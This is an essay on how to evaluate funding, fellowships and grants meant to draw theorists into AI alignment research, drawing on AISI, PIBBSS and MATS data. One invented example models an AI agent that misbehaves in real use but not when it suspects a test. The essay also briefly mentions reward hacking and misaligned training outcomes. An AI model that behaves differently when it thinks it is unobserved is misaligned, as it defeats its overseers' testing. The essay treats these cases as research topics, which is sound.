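Van Roy's case shows why the cutoff date matters. In his lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025), he calls reward hacking, where a system pursues the goal its designers specified in a way that defeats what they wanted, a chief concern of AI alignment. The notes are dated 1 December 2025, eleven weeks before AISI announced the awards, so they would count as earlier interest if the cutoff were the award date. But they came nearly three months after the application deadline, so they can't show whether he was interested in alignment before the call. An evaluator would have to look for older papers.

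The evaluator then collects each awardee's papers from, say, three years on either side of the cutoff and removes the titles, introductions, acknowledgements and dates, leaving the formal problem and the main result. Two people who know the discipline try to sort the papers into those from before the cutoff and those from after it.

Five papers of each kind can be sorted in 252 ways, so a coder who guesses has a 1 in 252 chance of sorting them all correctly and about a 10% chance (26 in 252) of misplacing at most one of each kind. One awardee's papers will therefore rarely be conclusive, but the results from many awardees could be. If the coders do no better than guessing overall, the grants probably changed little except how people described their work.

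Researchers also change subjects without any grant, so the evaluator should repeat the exercise with the applicants AISI turned down. The coders need to read the later papers in full to judge whether the new problem has anything to do with alignment. For work on incentives, they can check whether the main result depends on something true of AI systems but not of people or firms. For example, a developer can copy an AI system, erase its memory or change its goals by further training.

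The method doesn't have to be new, because funders recruit theorists for the methods they already know. Brooks says that Jiang will use standard statistical tools for rare events, which researchers seldom apply to language models. If a model fails on one prompt in a million, someone who tries 100,000 prompts has a 90% chance of seeing no failures. It would take about three million tests without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in a million. A standard method that could estimate the rate with far fewer tests would be useful to a safety team.

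Bergemann (Yale) and Morris (MIT) are harder to classify. They are known for mechanism design, which studies rules that lead self-interested people to a good outcome, and information design, which studies what those people should be told. With colleagues, they plan to model how an AI system adapts to its user's preferences over time. They will also study "memory design", meaning what a system should remember and forget.

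An invented example shows why forgetting could matter. Suppose an agent gains 1 if it misbehaves in real use and loses 10 if it misbehaves during a test. If it remembers that the tests are over, it will misbehave. If the developers erase that memory, it must assign some probability p to being in a test. The average gain from misbehaving is then (1 − p) − 10p, which is negative when p is above 1/11, or about 9%. The developers could therefore deter the agent from misbehaving by making one run in ten a test.

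My invented example would fail the test, because its calculation is the familiar one about a taxpayer who doesn't know whether the tax office will audit her. A paper could replace "taxpayer" with "AI agent" throughout and keep the same theorem. A more favourable reading is that the question is new for economists, who have had little practical reason to work out when employers should erase their employees' memories because employers can't do it.

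 A theorem about which memories to erase, when erasing them also makes the system less useful, would pass.

Silverstein and Ganguli, both at Stanford, work on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's weights during training. Today's optimisers produce strong models, but it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions training will reach. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca designed an alternative, Energy Conserving Descent, so that its behaviour would follow a known probability distribution. Suppose one training run in five produces a misaligned model. To discover that rate today, developers would have to train the model many times, which nobody can afford to do with a large model. If they knew the distribution, they might be able to calculate the rate and then change it, provided they could recognise the misaligned solutions.

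The project fits the UK AI Security Institute's *Learning Theory*, which calls for ways to control learning through the factors that influence it. The project will examine whether predictable training can steer a model towards aligned solutions. But the optimiser existed before the award, and the project will also test whether a technical change makes training faster and improves performance, which any AI company would want whether or not it cared about alignment. A paper would look like existing research relabelled as alignment if it reported only faster training, but not if it showed how to steer a model away from a misaligned solution. The same grant could produce both kinds of paper, so the evaluator should judge each one separately. For Ganguli, the comparison should also start before his 2022 grant.

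### What the 41 unfunded proposals could show

AISI turned down 41 of the proposals it shortlisted, and those applicants are a better comparison group than any prize or workshop has offered. The group is small, though. Suppose that 40% of the unfunded applicants go on to meet the rule for sustained research. By convention, a study should have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of reporting one that isn't there. The smallest difference d that meets this standard is roughly

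d = 1.96 × √[p̄(1 − p̄)(1/60 + 1/41)] + 0.84 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/60 + p₀(1 − p₀)/41]

In this formula, p₀ is the unfunded share (0.40), p₁ is the funded share (p₀ + d), and p̄ is the share across both groups. The two terms are about 0.20 and 0.08, so d is about 28 percentage points. The funded share would have to reach 68%, or 41 of the 60 in the funded group, compared with 16 of the 41 in the unfunded group.

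Few programmes are likely to have so large an effect. If the grants raised the share from 40% to 55%, that would mean nine additional researchers, but the study would have less than a one-in-three chance of detecting the difference. Spending £27 million would then work out at £3 million per additional researcher. This figure understates what the Alignment Project gets for its money, because the grants also pay for research while they last and may support students who continue.

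For theorists alone, the smallest detectable difference is larger, at roughly 38 points, because the funded group has only 30 of them and the unfunded group about 20. Adding the 700 or so applicants whom AISI rejected at the first stage would reduce the figure for the whole programme to about 19 points, if they had the same 40% baseline. But AISI judged those proposals weaker, so more of any difference between the groups would reflect selection rather than funding.

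Selection also affects the smaller comparison, because expert reviewers and a board chose the 60 they thought were better, partly on the teams' track records. The comparison could also understate the grants' effect. The 41 had spent weeks working with an AISI sponsor too, which may have been enough to interest some of them in alignment, and others may have found money elsewhere.

AISI could learn something more quickly by checking whether the 41 carried out their proposed projects without the grants. It already has the proposals and could look for matching papers. If most of the projects appeared within two years, many of the funded projects would probably have gone ahead without the grants too. If hardly any did, the money mattered, at least for the work described in the proposals. This check would help to show whether the grants paid for work that wouldn't otherwise have happened, but not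 whether anybody stayed in alignment.

The funded projects have already produced some output. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (September 2026), an experimental paper, acknowledges grants from both the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving. It came out only seven months after the awards. Because both funders paid for it, the paper can't be credited entirely to either one.

### Calls old enough to have results

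OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants*, which had an application deadline of 18 February 2024, are old enough for a follow-up. The program offered $10 million for research on aligning AI systems more capable than people, including interpretability and scalable oversight. According to Northwestern University's listing, *OpenAI*, researchers could get between $100,000 and $2 million, and graduate students could get fellowships of $150,000. The fellowships are especially interesting because graduate students are the people whose careers a grant is most likely to change.

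The University of Oxford's *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (2024) puts the acceptance rate below 2%. At that rate, even 40 awards would imply more than 2,000 applicants, a far larger comparison group than AISI has. The low rate also makes the selection problem severe, since the winners probably had unusually strong records already. Oxford's engineering department is one confirmed recipient, but its announcement of the award doesn't cover what the group did afterwards.

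The US National Science Foundation's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, also from 2023, may be easier to trace because the foundation publishes investigators' names and project summaries. There seems to be no published study of whether theorists funded by either programme went on to write papers, supervise students or work with safety teams. Until there is one, these calls show only that funders can attract applicants, which the Alignment Project has also shown.

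Open Philanthropy's earlier grants, made in April 2022, totaled $16.6 million, and Good Ventures names 24 recipients. The call was for projects working with deep learning systems, so it wasn't aimed at pure theorists, but it reached Ganguli and the game theorist Michael Wellman. Ganguli's 2026 award shows he was still interested in alignment funding four years later. Whether he meets the twelve-month rule depends on what he published after the 2022 grant ended.

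An evaluator could trace all 24 in a few days. The result would be more useful than another year of application figures from newer calls, though it would lack a comparison group unless the funder also named some unsuccessful applicants.

### When the next round doesn't come

In February 2026, both UK AISI and the government said that a second round of the Alignment Project would open that summer. By August, AISI had changed its website to say that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to run other academic grants.

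The website doesn't give a reason, but the money may have run out. In February the government described £27 million as available for alignment research. In August AISI wrote that it had awarded more than £27 million in the first round. If both figures are right, little or nothing was left for a second round.

A gap between calls matters most to people on short contracts. The first round took almost seven months from opening applications to announcing awards. The Canadian projects have $165,000 each for one year, with a possible second. A postdoc whose contract ends in February 2027 would have needed a new call to open by about July 2026, which is when AISI had led people to expect one. Those on the shortest projects may already have run out of money. Unlike a tenured professor, who can keep working on a theorem without a grant, a postdoc has to take whatever job is available, which may not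 be in alignment.

Other funders may fill some of the gap. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy had funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight work in 2024. At the exchange rate Transformer used, the Alignment Project's £27 million is about $36 million, or three times as much. Open Philanthropy has probably increased its spending since then, but one philanthropy would struggle to fund everyone whose grant runs out.

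The funding gap will also make the results harder to interpret. A postdoc who leaves alignment in 2027 may never have become interested in it, or may have wanted to stay and found no job, so an evaluator should ask why they left. A gap is more informative for professors, because those who keep publishing on alignment after the money stops have much less reason to relabel other work as alignment, apart from the hope of another grant.

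## Fellowships, residencies and visiting posts

Fellowships give theorists months of full-time work with a mentor who can tell them which problems are worth working on. Fellows also gain contacts and references that help them find their next job, even if a funder cancels its next call for applications. Residencies and visiting posts work in much the same way, except that visitors often join a group that may later hire them.

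Fellowship organisers have published far more about their alumni than the people who run prizes, workshops or grants. Fellowships look like the most successful of the four methods partly because nobody has counted the alumni of the other three.

### PIBBSS's first three cohorts

PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence, has published a retrospective on each of its first three cohorts.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
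|---|---|---|---|
| Fellows | 20 | 18 | 12 |
| Mentors | 14 | 11 | at least 9 |
| Seniority | mostly graduate level, some junior | late PhD or postdoc | higher again |
| Time together | two retreats, optional stay in Prague | two retreats, six weeks in Prague | one retreat, three months in London |

The 2022 fellows included about five philosophers, four researchers in physics and complex systems, and two economists. Many knew little or nothing about AI risk, so PIBBSS ran a six-week reading group before the fellowship began. Afterwards, PIBBSS estimated that 6 to 10 of the 20 had made interesting progress and that the programme had a significant counterfactual impact on 12. It based the second estimate on how little many of those 12 had known about alignment beforehand, which is a sensible reason to think they wouldn't otherwise have entered the field that summer. This doesn't show that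 they stayed, and PIBBSS acknowledged that it was largely too early to tell.

The organisers complained mainly that the 2022 fellows released too little work before the programme ended. They partly blamed academic incentives, which led fellows to aim for papers when a forum post would have been quicker. A funder who wants to recruit academics might mind this less, because a paper helps an academic's career and an evaluator can find it later. One project from 2022 became a conference paper by Sandbrink and colleagues in 2024, well past the twelve-month mark. But the paper is about whether reinforcement learning can model how learning changes across development, and a coder with a written definition of alignment might well not count it as alignment research.

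In 2023 PIBBSS required three written reports from each fellow, brought everyone to Prague for six weeks and finished with a public symposium. In *Retrospective*, the organisers, Nora and Dusan, wrote that they were pleasantly surprised by how committed the fellows seemed to AI risk research. They believed the programme had caused more moves into the field than the 12 in 2022, but gave no figure for 2023. The 2023 fellows also had about three years' more research experience on average, so either the new format or the fellows' greater experience could explain the improvement.

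Some of the 2023 work was theoretical. One mentor reported learning a fellow's theorem that a weak form of reflective stability is equivalent to dynamic consistency. Roughly, an agent wouldn't choose to change how it makes decisions if and only if it keeps to its earlier plans. Demski later took up a closely related question for ILIAD.

PIBBSS's best-documented case of a professor changing subject is Gabriel Weil, a lawyer at Touro University. He used the 2023 fellowship to start a paper on how liability law could make AI developers bear the cost of catastrophic risks. More than a year after the fellowship ended, PIBBSS described him as still working on legal theory and AI safety. He had joined its board by then, so an independent evaluator would want to check that description against his publications.

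The 2024 PIBBSS cohort spent all three months in London, in an office with many other AI safety researchers. It included ten full-time researchers, a part-time fellow and a journalist. The organisers dropped the closing retreat to save money and later regretted it. They also said that fellows needed a closer-knit cohort, more technical help with experiments and more structured support after the programme. For recruitment, support afterwards is probably the most important of these, because a visiting academic goes back to a department where nobody else may work on alignment.

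PIBBSS reports that six of eight mentors in 2024 rated their project's outcome at 7 out of 10 or higher. At MATS, the average mentor rating has been between 7.2 and 7.5 in each of four recent cohorts, so a 7 is roughly average. MATS mentors' ratings of different qualities also tended to rise and fall together, which suggests that they mostly reflect a general impression. Mentors also can't tell from a summer's work whether the fellow will still be doing it two years later.

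### The mathematicians of 2024

Going by their projects, four of the 2024 fellows did mainly mathematical or formal work. PIBBSS described their next steps soon after the fellowship.

| Fellow | Project | Next step reported |
|---|---|---|
| Yevgeny Liokumovich | Bayesian statistics of singular models | more collaboration, possibly doctoral students |
| Magdalena Wache | causality between levels of abstraction | a full paper |
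| Agustin Martinez Suñé | measurable safety guarantees for AI agents | a postdoc offer and a scholarship scheme in Argentina |
| Wesley Erickson | random noise in training | none |

Liokumovich is the most interesting of the four for a funder because he is an assistant professor at the University of Toronto and can supervise students. His field is geometric analysis. At PIBBSS he worked on singular learning theory. In a simplified form, the theory gives each solution that a learning system could settle on a score called its free energy:

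F ≈ nL + λ log n + c

Here n is the number of data points, L is the solution's average error, λ measures its complexity, and c is a constant. A Bayesian learner favours the solution with the lowest F. Researchers often focus on the first two terms because they dominate when n is large. Liokumovich worked on the constant and other small terms.

An invented example shows why these terms could matter. Suppose two solutions have the same error. The simpler has λ = 2 and c = 8, and the more complex has λ = 3 and c = 0. With 1,000 data points, log n is about 6.9, so the simpler solution scores 21.8 above the shared error term and the more complex one scores 20.7. The learner favours the lower score, so it prefers the complex solution until it has about 3,000 data points, then switches to the simpler one. Someone who ignored the constant would predict the simpler solution throughout.

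Researchers in developmental interpretability, who study how a network's internal structure forms during training, would like to predict such switches. But the theorem is about Bayesian statistics, so an evaluator who read only the main result could easily decide it wasn't alignment research. It also isn't clear how well the theory describes ordinary training. Guillaume Corlouer, a 2023 fellow, simulated small models and found that their behaviour matched the theory in some cases and seemed to conflict with it in others.

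PIBBSS wrote in its report on 2024 that Liokumovich might supervise doctoral students in AI safety, and in a later funding appeal that he planned to direct his own students towards singular learning theory. By December 2026, 27 months had passed since his fellowship ended, long enough for a student to begin and post a preprint. His students' names and thesis topics would show whether he carried out the plan. If even two of them work on alignment, the fellowship may have achieved more through him than through several fellows who took jobs at safety organisations.

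Martinez Suñé's case is easier to check because he was looking for a post, and the only question is whether he works on AI safety in it. PIBBSS credits his postdoc offer directly to the fellowship, though elsewhere in the same report it calls the offer informal. Wache's paper was largely a product of the fellowship, so she would need newer work to meet the rule for sustained research. All four could have met the rule from September 2025.

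Repeat support complicates the timing. After his 2023 fellowship, Corlouer became a PIBBSS affiliate, a longer paid position, and co-wrote a paper on lying in language models for a workshop in 2024. This is good evidence of continued interest, but PIBBSS was still paying him, so his twelve months should start when the second period of support ended.

### From the affiliate programme to Simplex

PIBBSS began hosting affiliates in January 2024 because some researchers needed more than a summer. Adam Shai and Paul Riechers went from this programme to Simplex, an organisation founded by Shai that applies computational mechanics to AI safety. Shai had spent more than a decade studying the neural basis of intelligent behaviour, most recently at Stanford.

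In 2024, Shai and colleagues published *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*. A simple example illustrates the idea. A source prints ones and zeros and has two hidden settings, equally likely at the start. It prints a 1 with probability 90% in the first setting and 50% in the second. After a single 1, the probability that the source is in the first setting rises from 50% to about 64%, and after two in a row it rises to about 76%. Predicting the next digit as well as possible requires keeping track of this probability.

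Shai and colleagues found that a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, tracks such probabilities when it learns to predict the output of a hidden process. Researchers can recover them from the residual stream, the internal record that each layer reads and adds to. If the method worked for more complicated beliefs in large models, a safety team could use it to check what a model represents as true.

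According to PIBBSS, Shai's post was the most upvoted research post of 2024 on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. It appeared while he had PIBBSS's support, so only his later papers can meet the twelve-month rule. ILIAD advertised both Shai and Riechers as attendees in August 2025, so they were still in the field then. PIBBSS also reported that Shai was about to take on scholars at MATS, which would make him a mentor within about a year of being recruited.

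PIBBSS was not solely responsible for this. MATS also lists Simplex among the start-ups its alumni co-founded. PIBBSS says that its adviser Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel was critical in finding Riechers and bringing him into AI safety. Gietelink Oldenziel also scouted Daniel Murfet of Timaeus. Two of the field's most prominent recruits from mathematics and physics therefore entered it partly because one well-connected person sought them out.

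Fernando Rosas, who studies complex systems, had written more than 125 peer-reviewed papers before he became an affiliate. He says he didn't know how to start in AI until he attended a PIBBSS retreat in March 2024. The retreat seems to have attracted him, and the affiliate programme then gave him the time and money to continue, so an evaluator who credited only one of them would overstate its effect and understate the other's.

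In the same appeal, PIBBSS estimated that an extra fellow would cost about $30,000 for three months and an affiliate about $50,000 for six, but warned that both figures might be too high. The fellow's cost is more than three times the $9,000 stipend paid in 2022. At that cost, the £1 million at the top of the Alignment Project's usual range would pay for roughly 44 fellows, though it would cover the stipends alone for a hundred or more.

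### What MATS knows about its alumni

MATS is much larger than PIBBSS and mostly recruits people for experimental work. In 2024 it surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 replied. MATS reported that 78% of them were working on alignment, 49% in jobs or internships and 29% as independent researchers. The independent researchers may include people living on short grants who had not found a job.

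Of the 72 respondents, 68% had published alignment research, most often a LessWrong post. But the survey included work published during the programme, and the summer 2023 alumni answered less than a year after finishing, so the figure is weak evidence of sustained research. If none of the alumni who didn't respond had published, the share of all alumni who had would be about 31%.

MATS also asked those who had published whether the programme had sped up their work. Ten per cent thought it had brought publication forward by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months. These are self-reports too, but they are more specific than a statement that MATS was helpful, and an evaluator could compare them with the dates of papers by people on the waiting list.

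MATS didn't report theorists' outcomes separately, but some of the individual answers came from theorists. One respondent was working on agent foundations at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Another, who appears to have gone to ARC, thought that without MATS they would have spent more time learning to code and would probably have done some agent foundations work later. A third had organised two conferences on singular learning theory and alignment, and said that probably neither would have happened without MATS. A fourth was a postdoc who worked on other topics and thought about alignment in their spare time, and most methods of counting would treat them as having left the field.

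More recent totals are impressive but hard to interpret. In August 2026, MATS claimed more than 630 researchers and 215 papers with over 17,000 citations. A year earlier, it claimed more than 450 researchers and 115 papers, though it counted only papers on arXiv. Both sets of totals include people who had only just started. MATS has also advertised that 80% of those who graduated before 2025 work on AI safety or security, and it repeated this figure in its publicity for autumn 2026. MATS didn't date the count in either advertisement, so it's unclear whether the group's retention rate barely changed or nobody had counted again.

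Theorists are easier to separate out in admissions data. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 687 of the 2,203 applicants for summer 2026 expressed interest in theory, and 36 of them received offers. Applicants could choose several tracks, and only 19 of the 126 people offered places hadn't chosen the empirical track, so at least 17 of the 36 chose both tracks. Some of them may have spent the summer running experiments.

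Another 39 people interested in theory reached the waiting list. They would make a useful near-miss group, but with so few people the study could reliably detect only differences of about 32 percentage points or more, assuming 40% of those on the waiting list went on to sustained research. Combining three similar cohorts would lower this threshold to about 19 points. The first useful results could come in autumn 2027.

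Kidd has suggested a different comparison, with junior researchers who get funding, move to a research hub and hope to find a mentor there. This seems fair for many MATS fellows. MATS reported that half of the fellows asked in summer 2023 said they might have done independent research without the programme, and 41% said they might have taken a job at a technology company (they could choose several answers). A tenured mathematician, though, would usually carry on with mathematics.

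### Looking up 647 people

Christopher Clay avoided low survey response by looking people up on LinkedIn. His *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* covers 647 current and former fellows from nine programmes, including 218 from MATS and 31 from PIBBSS. He estimated that around 80% of the alumni were still working in AI safety.

Clay extracted some of the data with AI tools and then judged by eye who counted, without a formal definition. He calls the result directional and wants help studying what would have happened otherwise. The sample also includes only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, and someone who has returned to pure mathematics may see little reason to mention it. PIBBSS had supported about 50 fellows by early 2025, so Clay's data leave out at least 19 of them.

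Clay's estimate matches MATS's own 80%, which he found encouraging. But MATS supplied a third of his sample, and both figures probably overrepresent people who are proud of the connection. According to *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, LASR Labs advertises that 90% of its alumni work in AI safety or security, but only in recruitment posts. Programmes that publish proper reports tend to give lower figures.

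Clay's counts of people who attended more than one fellowship are more reliable, because they require less judgement. Of the people he counted, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship, 80 before and 72 after. Among PIBBSS fellows, 8 of 31 had, five before and three after. Someone who moves from one three-month fellowship to another is still in AI safety, but hasn't yet found a lasting post. A commenter reasonably replied that some people need six months to change careers and others need three.

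Neither Clay's data nor MATS's surveys measure the effect of a fellowship, because neither includes people who didn't get one. MATS made offers to fewer than 6% of applicants in summer 2026. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* found that about 26% of that summer's applicants had applied before. Some of them must have stayed interested after MATS turned them down, and some will have worked on alignment in the meantime.

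### Posts inside a safety team

A visiting post at a safety team gives the visitor a mentor and gives the team time to assess a possible employee. The person who wrote ARC's review of theoretical progress in 2025 first interned there in 2022, so at least one intern has stayed connected to ARC for about three years. Outsiders can't tell whether that is typical unless ARC publishes how many interns it took in 2022 and what the others are doing now. Knowing whether the interns were already working on alignment before they arrived would also help show how much the internship contributed.

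ARC hopes to hire the visitors who are a good fit, so its ten-week internship also serves as a job interview. The proportion of interns who become staff is therefore a poor measure of recruitment, since it could be low because ARC had few vacancies or high because ARC invited only people it already expected to hire.

Scott Aaronson's two years on leave at OpenAI are the best example of a visit by an established theorist. A leave is easier to accept than a permanent move, and he had a professorship to return to. He is now back in Austin and can use his grant to recruit students and postdocs, which few people who left academia for a safety team could do.

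His case doesn't yet show that students followed him into the field. His advertisement shows that he wants to hire, and the grant pays for the people he finds, so what they work on after it ends will be better evidence. OpenAI also chose one of the best-known complexity theorists in the world and gave him eight times as long as a PIBBSS fellow gets. A less prominent professor might not have obtained the leave or the grant. He still finds good problems scarce, so even a long stay with a safety team may not give a theorist enough to work on.

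### Duration, mentorship or selection

Fellowships probably have a better record than weekend workshops, but they also last longer, provide a mentor and select participants more strictly. The best evidence on length comes from MATS, which lets some fellows continue for about six months after the main programme. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* gives publication counts by each fellow's latest cohort, which lets readers compare fellows who continued with those who didn't.

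| MATS programme | Published, main programme only | Published, continued into the extension |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth | 14 of 26 (54%) | 19 of 25 (76%) |
| Sixth | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) |
| Seventh | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) |
| Eighth | 10 of 21 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) |
| Total | 69 of 116 (59%) | 134 of 179 (75%) |

In all four programmes, fellows who continued on an extension were more likely to publish than those who didn't, by about 15 percentage points overall. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this. But people with promising projects are more likely to want an extension and to get one, and some of the extra papers came from the additional months of funded work. Fellows who didn't continue may also have left for jobs at companies that publish little. The figures are consistent with a benefit from longer support, but can't show how large it is.

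These numbers understate the case for giving theorists longer support. Three months is often too short to learn a new subject and prove something worth publishing, and MATS warns that results in its theory track usually take longer. MATS has now launched a residency of 6 to 24 months. If it admits similar theorists for different lengths of time, funders could compare them afterwards and learn more about the effect of duration than they can from the existing data.

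The evidence on mentors consists mostly of what fellows say about them. In summer 2023, 61% of MATS scholars credited their mentor with at least half the value of the programme. When MATS surveyed older alumni, 72% rated mentorship as a significant or the most valuable part of the programme, and 82% said the same of their peers. When MATS asked in its 2025 survey how the programme had helped, respondents most often cited research and technical skill (32), compared with 30 for a stronger CV, 24 for connections and 21 for a mentor's reference. MATS nonetheless concluded that connections and a stronger CV dominated.

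In 2023 PIBBSS let a handful of fellows work without a mentor, and Nora and Dusan thought this had essentially worked well. They had picked these fellows for their ability to work independently, so the result doesn't apply to beginners. Fellows with little research experience had struggled in 2022. But an established theorist may need an introduction to the field, and somebody to run experiments, more than weekly supervision. PIBBSS now pairs some of its theorists with machine learning engineers for this reason.

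The evidence for selection is more direct. MATS tried to predict from application data which fellows would publish. Given one fellow who later published and one who didn't, its model picked the right one about three times in four, while guessing would be right half the time. The true accuracy is probably lower because MATS tested the model on the same people it had used to build it, and each cohort had fewer than 90 people. Still, the strongest predictor in the two most recent cohorts was the score for an applicant's existing publication record, so alumni publications may partly reflect whom a fellowship admits.

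Selection therefore seems the most likely explanation for much of the 80% retention that MATS and Clay report. It is a weaker one for PIBBSS's early cohorts, because many of those fellows had barely encountered alignment and had less reason to stay in it. PIBBSS also had to persuade them that the subject was worth their time, which takes more than a talk. I expect the extra months to matter most for people like them and least for MATS applicants on a second or third attempt.

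ILIAD could help to test this, because it holds a five-day conference and has also helped to run a London residency for mathematicians and physicists. Both attract similar people through the same network. An evaluator could compare residents with conference attendees who had the same training and no earlier alignment papers. If the residents were much more likely to be publishing on alignment two years later, the extra time would be a plausible reason. The comparison would be more convincing if it also included applicants who narrowly missed a place in the residency.

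## How funders have evaluated their own programmes

Funders have evaluated their programmes by surveying people in the field, looking up past grantees and building cost-effectiveness models. Most of these evaluations cover AI safety as a whole, or wider causes, so theorists make up a small part of the data and are not identified separately. The evaluators have often been open about the weaknesses of their methods, but they have rarely named a grant that a funder made or refused because of their findings.

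### Asking successful people what helped them

In 2020 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, invited 242 people to explain how they had come to their work, and 217 did so. Many worked on AI risk or biosecurity, or planned to. It offered each person $200 to answer questions that took about three hours.

The survey's 90% response rate is excellent, but Open Philanthropy had chosen to survey people whom its advisers already expected to do a great deal of good. Its guidelines told advisers to nominate someone only if they would give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to keep that person in the field. Some advisers worked for organisations the survey asked about.

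A survey of successful people leaves out everyone who attended the same programmes and then did something else. Suppose 20 of one workshop's 1,000 participants ended up in the survey, and 10 of another's 30. If they all credited their workshop, the first would look twice as important, although its success rate was 2% and the other's was 33%. Open Philanthropy warned that it hadn't adjusted its results for the size or cost of each influence.

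Open Philanthropy assigned credit in several ways. Respondents first named, unprompted, the four factors in their lives that had most increased the good they expected to do. Later they rated a list of 34 organisations, writings and discussion groups. "Slightly helped" scored 1 point, "helped" 3 and "helped a lot" 10, with matching negative scores for hindrance. Open Philanthropy also weighted each respondent by how much good it expected their career to do.

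These choices can affect a programme's score more than the respondents' answers do. Suppose ten junior researchers with a weight of 10 each said that a workshop had slightly helped them, worth 1 point, and one prominent researcher with a weight of 100 said that a fellowship had helped a lot, worth 10 points. Both programmes would score 10 without the weights, but with them the workshop would score 100 and the fellowship 1,000. Open Philanthropy kept the weights private and acknowledged that people who had been in the field longer tended to get higher ones. That would count against programmes that recruit newcomers.

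Prompting respondents with a list also made a large difference. Open Philanthropy came first or second when people saw the list, but 13th or 15th when they had to think of influences unaided. It ran the survey and knew who had given which answers, so it advised readers to mostly ignore its own ranking. Its staff had thought it plausible that a few programmes were more than 100 times as influential as others, but changed their minds when the best performers scored only about 40 times as many points as the worst.

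Coefficient Giving ran a similar survey in 2023, with 329 respondents. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), by a member of its staff, reports that 60% of them listed something the writer's team was funding among their top four influences. University groups led with 25%, and six people (2%) named MATS. The writer cautions that some respondents came through organisations that do this kind of recruitment, and that they may have had Coefficient Giving's grantees in mind because it ran the survey.

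MATS probably scored so low because the survey mainly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, when MATS was new. It is now one of the team's biggest grantees. Open Philanthropy estimated in 2020 that people often take two to four years to go from hearing about these ideas to being known to its advisers. At that pace, a theorist who first heard of alignment through a 2026 grant call wouldn't appear in such a survey until 2028 at the earliest.

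The article also includes testimonials, which the writer admits are somewhat cherry-picked. Ryan Kidd, who went from a physics PhD to running MATS, ranks seven influences on his career, with his university's effective altruism group first and the MATS research programme last. Sixth is an unsuccessful application to the Center on Long-Term Risk. Applying introduced him to ideas that influenced his later work at MATS, but a near-miss comparison would count him as someone the Center hadn't helped.

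The writer's team gave away more than $150 million in 2025. The article uses the surveys to argue that such work is effective, but it doesn't name any grant that the team started or stopped because of the surveys.

### Looking up past grantees

An evaluator can avoid looking only at successes by starting with a list of everyone who was funded. *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021) does this for two rounds of a fund that mostly makes small, speculative grants. Sempere searched Google and two forums for each grantee and judged how the grant had turned out.

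| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Sempere left out five more grants, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest. He put the success rate at 30 to 40%, which is close to the 41% of the money that went to grants in the first two rows. By number of grants the rate is 48%, and it would be 74% if all six of the unknown grants had succeeded. That is a real possibility, because when he followed up with some grantees who had seemed to produce nothing, he found work that was unpublished or hard to find.

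He compared each grant with what he thought the fund could expect from it, so his categories don't show what would have happened without the money. They also depend on how ambitious the fund was. A grantee who proved a minor theorem could be rated above one who proved a better theorem if the fund had expected less of the first.

Sempere observed that grantees did significantly better if they already had experience of the work they proposed. He suggested that people may first do such work for free, show that they can do it, and get paid later. A fund that acted on this finding would probably raise its success rate by choosing people already doing alignment research, but it would recruit fewer newcomers.

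One of his published examples also shows how hard it is to evaluate work outside one's expertise. The fund gave $50,000 to a community centre in Moscow whose website was in Russian, which he couldn't read, so he relied largely on the organiser's account. A generalist would have similar trouble evaluating a complexity theorist's proofs.

Sempere could do the review with little effort partly because the fund had explained many of its decisions. For example, the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) gives reasons for $875,150 in awards to 21 grantees. A fund could make later reviews even easier by writing down what it expects from each grant, such as a preprint within two years. Some of the fund members who were shown Sempere's full review found it at least somewhat useful. He was surprised that neither the fund nor one of its large donors had already done something similar.

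### A prize, a workshop and a party on one scale

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, commissioned cost-effectiveness models in 2023 that put different ways of recruiting machine learning researchers on a single scale. The unit is the quality-adjusted research year, or QARY. One QARY is roughly a year's work by an average research scientist on adversarial robustness, the study of how to make AI systems hard to fool. For each participant, the modellers calculated:

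QARYs = researcher type × ability × sum over the career of (research time × relevance of topic × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI)

They did this with and without the programme and took the difference. They counted a professor as ten scientists and a doctoral student as a tenth of a scientist.

| Programme | Cost | QARYs gained | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social event at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
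| Workshop at NeurIPS | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Prize for detecting trojans (hidden flaws in a model) | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Paying a scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Paying a doctoral student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

If the model's estimates are taken literally, a party is more than 800 times as cost-effective as supporting a doctoral student. The modellers had no records of what participants did afterwards. Instead, they asked practitioners to estimate how much each programme would shift people's research, then adjusted the answers for consistency. They said this wasn't a robust method and recommended comparing participants' research before and after a programme with that of a control group.

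For the two rows about paying researchers, the modellers assumed that all benefit ends when the funding does, but for the party they assumed that a slight change in research interests lasts for years. The first assumption leaves out the main argument for grants, that they produce students who stay in the field. By the modellers' own weights, a new graduate is worth 0.67 of a scientist on average, nearly seven times as much as a student. If the student did stay, much of the benefit would probably come after the grant ended, when the modellers counted none.

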